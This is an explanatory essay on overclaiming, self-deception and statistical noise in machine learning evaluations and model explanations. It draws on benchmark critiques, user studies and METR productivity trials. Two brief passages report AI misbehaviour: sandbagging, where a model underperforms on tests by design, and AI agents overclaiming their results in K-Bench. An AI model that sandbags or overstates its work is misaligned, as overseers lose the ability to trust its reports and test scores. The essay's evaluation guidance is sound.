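# Overclaiming and self-deception in evaluating machine learning results and model explanations

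## From a measurement to a claim about a model

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nobody can tell what the model is able to do by reading its code, so researchers test it and describe the results. Overclaiming means stating more than the evidence supports, while underclaiming means denying or understating a competence that the evidence supports or has not ruled out.

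The wording matters beyond academic papers. Companies cite test scores in product announcements, and under the European Union's AI Act such scores help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025).

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a team wants a model that solves school arithmetic word problems, each with four possible answers. It collects 10,000 problems and splits them into three sets. Most become training data, which a procedure uses to adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers to these problems improve. A smaller share becomes validation data, which the team uses to choose between versions of the model, such as a larger and a smaller one. The last 1,000 are test data, which the team holds back until it has made every choice. It does this because a model can memorise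 problems it has seen, and a team that repeatedly checks test results while still making choices can end up with a model that does well on that test but poorly on other problems.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The test of 1,000 problems becomes a benchmark if other teams adopt it and also score models by the share of right answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by human votes. The state of the art is the best result so far on a benchmark.

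A baseline is the simpler or older method that a team compares a new one against. Here it could be last year's model, or a ten-line program that adds up every number in the question. An ablation removes or disables one part of a system to see how much the result depends on it. For example, if the new model comes with a calculator, the team switches the calculator off and runs the test again.

A control is a comparison that differs from the main experiment only in the factor under test. Suppose the team trained its model for an extra week on worked solutions and credits the solutions for a higher score. The control is the same model trained for an extra week on other text. Without that comparison, the higher score could be due entirely to the additional training time. The null is the result a measurement gives when the claimed effect is absent. With four options per problem, random guessing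 scores about 25%, so a score of 27% is barely above the null.

### Four claims from one score

Suppose the new model solves 870 of the 1,000 problems and last year's model solves 850. The team could make any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | Example | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "The model got 87% on this test." | The exact model version, prompt, settings and scoring code |
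| Comparison | "It is better than last year's model." | Equal care in setting up both models, repeat runs, enough problems to rule out chance |
| Ability | "It can reason about quantities." | Other tests of the same ability, altered versions of the problems, checks for easier routes to the right answer |
| Mechanism | "It turns the text into an equation and solves it." | Experiments that change the part of the model credited with the work, with controls |

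Even a claim about a model's score needs to say how the score was measured. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model Llama-65b scored about 30% lower on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, under one evaluation program than under two others. The programs differed in tiny details of prompt formatting.

Comparing models adds to this problem. Machine translation researchers use a score called BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. According to *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), unreported choices, such as converting capitals to lowercase, can together change BLEU by as much as 1.8 points, while the gap between first and second place on one translation leaderboard was 0.14. Results can also vary by chance from one run to the next, because models start from random numbers,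 which are determined by a number called the seed.

A claim about a model's ability needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a linear algebra textbook, from a construct, which is abstract, such as mathematical reasoning. In the paper's example, a system solves 75% of a set of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that it can also do the textbook exercises, but weak evidence for "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning", which includes common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking. To support a claim about a construct, researchers need to show that the score rises and falls with scores on other tests of the same ability and does not simply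 track something else, such as memorisation. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure is called its construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found inadequate construct validity in many of them.

A test that fails to establish reasoning can still support a narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues make this point about GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Accuracy on GPQA can support the claim that a system answers specialised multiple-choice questions in those sciences. It gives far less support to the claim that the system has a general reasoning ability that carries over to new fields, though developers have presented it as evidence of this. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) gives policymakers a simpler version of the check, which is to ask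 what is being claimed, what the test covered, and whether the two match.

The best-known case against ability claims is an older paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Raji, Bender and colleagues. Its title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum of "everything in the whole wide world" and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper examines two benchmarks that the field had come to treat as tests of general ability: ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). In 2021, Microsoft called a win on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI". GLUE's tasks are all in English, and its makers chose them from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues. They selected partly by licence, file format and how much room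 was left for improvement. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China.

Raji and colleagues show, from how the benchmarks came about, that a high GLUE score does not prove general language understanding. They do not measure how far the score carries over to other tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues note that training methods that do better across several benchmarks also tend to do better on new tasks. A benchmark can therefore help identify the better method even if it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

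No score can establish how a model produces its answers, because two models can give the same 870 right answers in different ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes evidence that bears on this question. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages. They checked that the pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. Then they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, and when asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Such an intervention distinguishes a cause of the behaviour from something that merely accompanies it. Without this test, an explanation may be plausible (people find it convincing) but not faithful (it does not accurately describe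 what the model computed).

Separate pieces of good evidence do not always join into one argument. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, writes this as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are two inferences and "Warr" means that the evidence is good enough for the purpose at hand. Take the arithmetic model again. One study shows that it does well on new problems of the same type, and another shows that pupils learn more with a tutoring app built on it. Both can be sound, and the benchmark may still tell a school nothing about the app, if the app runs a later version of the model or the pupils ask other kinds of question. Sellers of legal research tools provide a real case of a missing link. They advertised their products as free of invented content because of how they had built them, and a later evaluation found such content on more than 17% of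 queries.

### A working meaning for "understanding"

Claims about a model's abilities often use the word "understand", but few authors define it. For testing purposes, a model understands a task if its answers stay the same when someone changes details that should not matter, and change when someone changes details that should. In the arithmetic problems, changing Anna to Priya should not affect the answer, but changing three apples to five, or "gave away" to "received", should.

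*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid world laid out as text. The model could then use direction words that the examples had not covered, even when the experimenters rotated the whole world. It failed when they scrambled the link between words and directions. This is the pattern one would hope for, since a rotation keeps the relations between directions and a scramble destroys them. McCoy and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. Newer reasoning models do much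 better at this but still show some of the effect. People show it too, for example when they overlook typos in predictable sentences, so the size of the gap matters more than its existence.

Anyone running such a test has to look at individual answers as well as the average. If δᵢ is the change in score on problem i, the average change is L = (1/N) Σ δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel. Reynolds pairs this with a measure of instability, INS = (1/N) Σ |δᵢ|, in which they cannot cancel. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, while instability was typically almost seven points. Reporting only the average would have made the models look stable. The 32 comparisons behind these figures share questions and involve related models, so the figures describe one dataset rather than evaluations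 in general.

Philosophers dispute whether behaviour of this kind is enough for understanding. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions fluently by following a rule book, without understanding any of it. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. His example challenges the working meaning above, because the table could already contain every altered problem. In practice a tester can write new alterations after training has ended, which makes a pure lookup table an unlikely explanation for steady success. That does not answer Block, whose point is about what understanding is. Beckmann and Queloz respond by looking inside the model. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and argue that present models contain some mechanisms that deserve the word and others that amount to shallow pattern-matching,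 so the useful question is which mechanism handles a given task.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model can learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller say it cannot, because words must connect to something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill reply that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text does contain. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Van Duijn and colleagues regard the dispute as partly about terminology. Whichever side is right, experiments can determine how well a model's performance holds up when the task changes.

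### Overclaiming, self-deception, error and fraud

Whether a statement is an overclaim depends on the evidence for it, not on what the author believed. Suppose the team falsely writes that its model can reason about quantities. This is an honest error if a bug in the scoring code counted blank answers as correct and the team had checked its code with reasonable care. It is self-deception if a team member saw the model fail on reworded problems, decided that the rewording was clumsy and looked no further. Self-deception here means coming to believe one's own overclaim because one did not seek the evidence against it or explained it away. It is fraud if the team made up the figure of 870. Raji and colleagues mention that the Chinese company Baidu cheated deliberately, breaking the rules of ImageNet to improve its marketing.

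Since the definition does not depend on belief, it also covers text that AI systems write. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, had three judges label the faults in each run. Overclaiming was the most common of the 16 labels, appearing in 31.4% of the judges' assessments. The judges often disagreed about it. At least one judge saw overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, but all three saw it in only 12.9%.

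It is hard to tell from outside how much of this is deliberate. Leech and colleagues catalogue 44 questionable practices, nearly all of them short of outright fraud. They mark 26 as plausibly accidental, but not overclaiming, underclaiming, or treating a narrow benchmark as if it measured the general ability. Stanford HAI writes that companies and researchers may exaggerate "intentionally or unintentionally". That view seems closer to the truth, because an author can deliberately choose the word "reasoning" and sincerely believe that it fits.

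### How the list of faults grew

The standard early account is Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). It identifies four faults and takes several of its examples from their own papers.

- **Speculation presented as explanation.** A 2015 paper credited the success of batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks, to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". It never specified how to measure that shift. Another paper soon repeated the idea as well known, and later work suggested that it was wrong.
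- **Failure to identify the source of a gain.** Authors change several things at once and skip the ablations. One change may account for the whole improvement, and readers conclude that they need them all.
- **"Mathiness".** Equations impress where they should clarify. A senior colleague once told Lipton that a paper needed more of them. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method, included a theorem about a simpler class of problem than the one the method was for, and the proof later turned out to be incorrect.
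- **Misuse of language.** A 2017 paper reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The classifier sorted images like those in its training data, while a dermatologist has to deal with whatever comes through the door.

In terms of the four claims, untested explanations and missing ablations lead to unsupported claims about mechanism, and loose language presents a score as an ability. Lipton and Steinhardt picked their examples by hand and described their belief that the faults were spreading as speculation, so their paper doesn't show how common the faults were. They also reported a fair objection to requiring such checks. The breakthrough ImageNet paper combined several techniques without ablations, and some of the techniques proved unnecessary, but the experiments needed so much computation that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt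 replied that in many cases the checks take only a few extra days.

Later authors added faults that the 2018 list lacks. Liao and colleagues drew on 107 earlier critiques and separated failures within one benchmark from failures to carry over to another problem. Leech and colleagues sorted most of their catalogue into contamination (test questions or answers that find their way into a model's development), cherrypicking and misreporting. Contamination is missing from Lipton and Steinhardt's four, and it became a much larger concern once developers trained models on text from across the web. Leech and colleagues show that each kind of fault can occur but do not estimate how often. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 studies, added "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on a test by design, and "safetywashing", in which a supposed safety score mostly tracks general capability.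 Advice on how to evaluate AI had also accumulated by 2026, when *Evaluation Cards* extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies.

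## Why researchers believe results and explanations they have not tested

In *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), a speech to graduating students at Caltech, the physicist Richard Feynman warned that "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool". The title refers to South Sea islanders who, in Feynman's telling, had watched wartime planes bring in goods. To bring the planes back, they built runways and a wooden control hut, where a man sat wearing wooden headphones, but no planes landed. Feynman thought that some research similarly copied the form of science but lacked its honesty, which required researchers to report everything that might make their results invalid.

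Richard Feynman wanted scientists to avoid misleading implications as well as false statements. His example was an advertisement saying that Wesson Oil does not soak through food. This was true, but no oil soaks through food at some temperatures, and every oil, including Wesson, does at others. The advertisement misled people by implying that the brand was special. A machine learning paper can overclaim in the same way by reporting a correct score and leaving readers to assume that an older model would have done worse.

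### Unequal scrutiny

Feynman's main example of scientists fooling themselves is the measurement of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan measured it with falling oil drops and got a value slightly too low because he had the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later measurements rose gradually when they should have jumped to the right value. Feynman thought that physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a number close to his did not look so hard. He inferred this from the sequence of published values and cited no laboratory records, so the story illustrates self-deception well but is weak evidence that it occurred.

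Unequal scrutiny means checking a disappointing result harder than a pleasing one. It is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a machine learning team may expect its new training method to improve a score. If the score drops, someone checks the code, the data and the settings, but if it rises, the team starts writing the paper. This can look like diligence, because nobody lies and every bug the team fixes is real.

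Suppose a team tries 100 ideas, of which 20 help. Bugs hide 2 of the 20 real gains and make 8 of the 80 useless ideas look good, so at first 26 ideas look good and 74 don't. The results the team reports will depend on which ones it checks for bugs.

| Results the team debugs | Number checked | Gains reported | False gains | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| Only the disappointing ones | 74 | 28 | 8 | 29% |
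| Only the pleasing ones | 26 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

If the team debugs only the disappointing results, it finds the two hidden gains but removes none of the false ones. After checking 74 results, it may well feel that its work is thoroughly tested. Checking the 26 pleasing results instead would have taken about a third of the effort and removed every false gain, but the team would have missed the two hidden ones.

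The damage depends heavily on how many of the ideas are good. If a share p of ideas truly help, and bugs flatter a share q of the useless ones, then debugging only the disappointments leaves this share of false gains:

q(1 − p) / (p + q(1 − p))

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, this comes to 29%. If only 5 ideas in 100 help, it rises to 66% with the same rate of bugs. These numbers are invented, and they assume that debugging always finds the bug and never adds a new one. In practice, each time the team edits the code for a useless idea and runs it again, they can add a new bug that inflates the score, and they will probably stop looking for bugs once the score improves.

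### Explanations that seem to need no test

An explanation of how a model works can be even easier to accept than a score, because if it makes sense, it doesn't seem to need checking. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they understand something far more deeply than they do. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they try to explain it.

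Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for a related error in how people read explanations of machine learning models. They showed 200 people online four kinds of explanation, all accurate accounts of simple models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it gave no information about. For example, a rejected loan applicant who learns the smallest change that would have reversed the model's decision still does not know which factor mattered most.

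Participants best understood the charts that rank a model's inputs by importance and the diagrams that map its decisions, but they also read too much into these most often. Participants who overinterpreted them were more confident than those who recognised their limits. The explanations were accurate and the errors came entirely from how participants interpreted them, so even a faithful explanation can lead to an overclaim.

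*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) says that practitioners, like other users, often overlook whether an explanation is faithful and tend to choose between conflicting explanations by the popularity of the method. For both claims it cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists who use interpretability tools, which are programs that produce explanations of a model's decisions.

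Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) report the most detailed figures in *HIVE*. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruiting all 950 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw photographs, a model's predictions about them, and explanations from one of four methods. GradCAM and BagNet colour the parts of a photo that counted towards the prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photo to pieces of training photos.

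In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four predictions, each with an explanation, and had to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results for bird photographs, which were chosen because most people cannot tell similar species apart.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four, when the model was right |
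|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With GradCAM, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. When choosing among four options, they did well if the model was right, but if it was wrong they picked the correct option only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GradCAM therefore gave almost no help when the model was wrong, which is when an explanation is most useful.

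Kim and colleagues attribute participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, but their design can't quite establish this because it had no comparison group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge. People who can't tell two warblers apart may tend to agree with a prediction even without an explanation. The experiments show that the explanations failed to expose errors, but not that they caused participants to believe the wrong predictions.

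In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 participants answer questions about short texts with help from an AI that was wrong half the time by design. Some groups saw explanations and others did not. The more people trusted the AI and liked its explanations, the worse they did. Participants rated one method, integrated gradients, lowest for helpfulness and trust, yet the group that used it scored highest. Two groups with no explanation outscored the group that read explanations by ChatGPT, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Distrust is more useful when an AI is wrong half the time, so the link between trust and poor performance might be weaker with a more accurate AI.

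In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) found that explanations can still help people predict a model's answers. They studied belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In their first experiment, 123 participants read a passage and a question and predicted which words a model would choose as its answer. One model was good at the task, and the other followed an absurd rule of picking the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared.

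Without explanations, participants predicted the absurd model's answer 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time. They were mostly predicting what they would have said themselves. When the experimenters highlighted the words that most influenced the model, correct predictions rose to 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with a simpler method based on plain gradients. For the good model, integrated gradients did better, with 84% correct predictions compared with 79% for the simpler method. A researcher who tested only the good model would have recommended integrated gradients without knowing how much of the success came from the participants' own knowledge. The differences between the methods are modest, but the reason to include a model that behaves strangely holds whichever method is better.

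### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People also misjudge results that they have produced themselves. The research group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) found a striking case when it tested whether AI tools make programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The effect is

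S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecasts by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and hours of experience with the tools hardly changed their minds. One likely reason is that each developer did each task only once, so someone who finished in 90 minutes with AI never found out how long it would have taken without it.

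The slowdown is much less certain than the misjudgement. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warned against assuming the same slowdown in other settings, because these developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well and were using the tools of early 2025.

METR's later results point towards a speed-up. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers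 said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

By November 2026 METR was comparing newer models with older ones. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), where everyone used AI, people with the newer of two models needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Citing the 2025 slowdown as evidence about current tools would therefore be an overclaim. The 2025 trial remains good evidence that skilled people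 can be wrong by 39 percentage points about their own work.

It is unclear whether such a large gap persists among professionals. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to questions about how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of these questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less well.

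*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both expected and actual time savings from using a chatbot on simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist, in three experiments with 2,691 people in total. Participants expected to save 55.7 seconds per task on average. The measured saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier tasks the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower. Participants predicted their unaided times quite accurately.

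Practice with the chatbot made the error worse. People who had just done two tasks with it chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were more inclined to believe that it saved time. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the study shows that the average belief was wrong but does not identify which individuals were wrong.

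None of these experiments asked researchers to judge their own papers. Most participants in *HIVE* knew little about machine learning, and METR's developers were estimating their own speed, with no publication depending on the answer. Researchers know more about their subject, which might protect them, but their careers also benefit from good results. Expertise alone does not guarantee accurate estimates, since the machine learning experts in METR's trial were less accurate than the developers.

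### Ways to catch one's own errors

Several habits could counter these errors. The evidence that they work is weaker than the evidence that the errors occur, because none of these studies compared research teams that use the habits with teams that do not.

The simplest habit is to write down, before running an experiment, what result would refute the idea. The team with the arithmetic model could agree to drop the claim that the model reasons about quantities if accuracy falls by more than five points when the problems are reworded. That would make it much harder to blame the fall on clumsy rewording afterwards. Feynman wanted scientists to commit to publishing a test's result whichever way it came out. Some researchers go further and register their whole plan in advance, as Yu and colleagues did.

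It also helps to write down a prediction before seeing the result. METR could show how wrong its developers were only because it had collected their forecasts and then measured the times. The developers would not have found the mistake from memory, since they still believed at the end that AI had saved them time. In the experiment by González and colleagues, participants committed to each prediction before they saw the model's answer. Those who had explanations became more accurate after about 15 examples, while those without them did not improve. Feedback seems to help when people have something to learn from, such as explanations. It can also reduce overconfidence a little. After participants in *HIVE* saw their scores, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good.

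Blind assessment withholds information that could sway a judgement. For example, a person can grade answers without knowing which model wrote them, or look for bugs before seeing the score. Looking for bugs first would remove the cause of unequal scrutiny. *HIVE* provides slight evidence that extra information can hurt. With photographs of everyday objects, participants were about two to four percentage points worse at picking the right explanation when they were told what the photo showed. Some experiments cannot be blinded, including METR's, because developers always know whether they are using AI.

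A team can also give a colleague the job of breaking the result. Feynman's favourite example of this kind of scrutiny was an experimenter named Young, who in 1937 tried to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept going to the door where the food had been before. Young repainted the doors to match, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor to hide the laboratory lights, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He discovered that they were recognising the sound of the floor, so he put the corridor on sand. According to Feynman, later experimenters ignored this work because Young had not discovered anything about rats.

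METR scrutinized its own surprising result in a similar way. It examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, including faults in the experiment, and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. Few pleasing results get that much scrutiny. A colleague with limited time for checking should start with the results the team most wants to publish, since in the example of 100 ideas all eight false gains were among the 26 that looked good at first.

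## Random variation mistaken for improvement

A new method can score higher without being better, even when the code has no bugs. Training the same model with another seed, or testing it on other questions of the same kind, would change the score a little. Until a team knows how large these changes are, it cannot tell whether a gain of one or two points came from the method.

### Where the variation comes from

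A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have written, and one model might do better on a different sample. Language models add a second source of variation, because they usually pick each word at random from several likely ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes 20 runs of each of nine models on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems on which one extra right answer adds more than three points. Accuracy varied by up to 15%, though only the seed for picking words changed.

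Agents work through a task in many steps, and any step can go differently from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each set-up ten times, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A two-point improvement between single runs could therefore be luck, and reporting only the best run would inflate the score. Larger gaps can still be convincing. When the researchers changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, the same model scored between 18.2% and 21.4%, well below its worst run at the original setting.

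That lower setting was zero, at which a model always picks the most likely next word. In practice its answers can still vary, although in theory this setting removes the randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight.

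The cause was batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference is enough to change which one ranks first. After the lab fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the server became slower. The effect can also change scores. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy on AIME'24 varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batching.

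Training can add even more variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and saw no gain in accuracy. For several weeks they blamed their training text and built five more collections, none of which helped. Then they trained one version three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread exceeded every difference they had been trying to explain. The low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so its score may reflect an occasional breakdown rather than ordinary variation between seeds.

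The number of seeds that each version needs is roughly

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between training runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 seeds for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. Three runs give only a rough value for σ, so these numbers are rough too.

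A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell whether a higher one comes from a better model or from more computing resources, although differences in resources are not random. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, under different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the agent could install bigger tools and solve tasks it had failed before. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Terminal-Bench's developers used the same method to set new limits in version 4.0.

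### Standard errors and paired comparison

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score on one random set of questions and the score on an endless supply of them. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Suppose model A gets 80.0% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 81.5%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.8 points, so B's lead of 1.5 points is smaller than its own standard error. By convention, a lead counts as statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good models would produce such a gap only 5% of the time.

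This calculation treats the models as if they had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, so the team can compare them question by question.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 40 |
| A wrong | 55 | 145 |

The 905 questions on which the models did equally well tell the team nothing about which is better. On the other 95, if the models were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to be the one that got it right, like heads and tails in a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 95 tosses has a standard deviation of √95, or about 9.7. B's lead on these questions is 55 − 40 = 15, so

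z = 15 / √95 ≈ 1.5

Pairing has cut the standard error from 1.8 points to about 1.0, but the gap is still not established, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +3.4 points. Nor does this result show that the models are equal, since B could be three points better. If the true gap is 1.5 points and the models disagree as often as they did here, the team would need about 3,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

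Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. The team can gain more by collecting several answers to each question and averaging them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance in two:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the sampled answers

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 points before an unpaired test finds a significant difference. A paired test, which compares the models problem by problem, reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers to each problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that noise in paired comparisons usually came more from variation in a model's answers to the same question than from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first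 kind of noise, so a thousand answers to each of the 30 AIME problems would still leave the uncertainty that comes from testing only 30 problems.

Lowering the temperature makes answers steadier, but it is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers to each question. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. This turns the variation within each question into variation between questions, which averaging repeated answers cannot reduce. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance that remains after averaging.

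The simple formula also fails when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Understated standard errors may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

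Testing every pair of models in a large table also produces false differences. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if all twenty were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to such tables.

### Leads that depend on a few tasks

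Many benchmarks average a model's results over several tasks, and one or two of those tasks can decide which model ranks first. Oh (2026), in *Position*, uses three diagnostics to find such cases. Suppose model A has a better average than model B over k tasks, and let δᵢ be A's lead on task i, which is negative where A does worse.

| Diagnostic | Formula | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | d = mean of δᵢ ÷ standard deviation of δᵢ | 0.2 or less |
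| Win rate | WR = number of tasks with δᵢ > 0 ÷ k | 0.6 or less |
| Breakdown point | BP = fewest tasks whose removal ends A's lead ÷ k | 0.2 or less |

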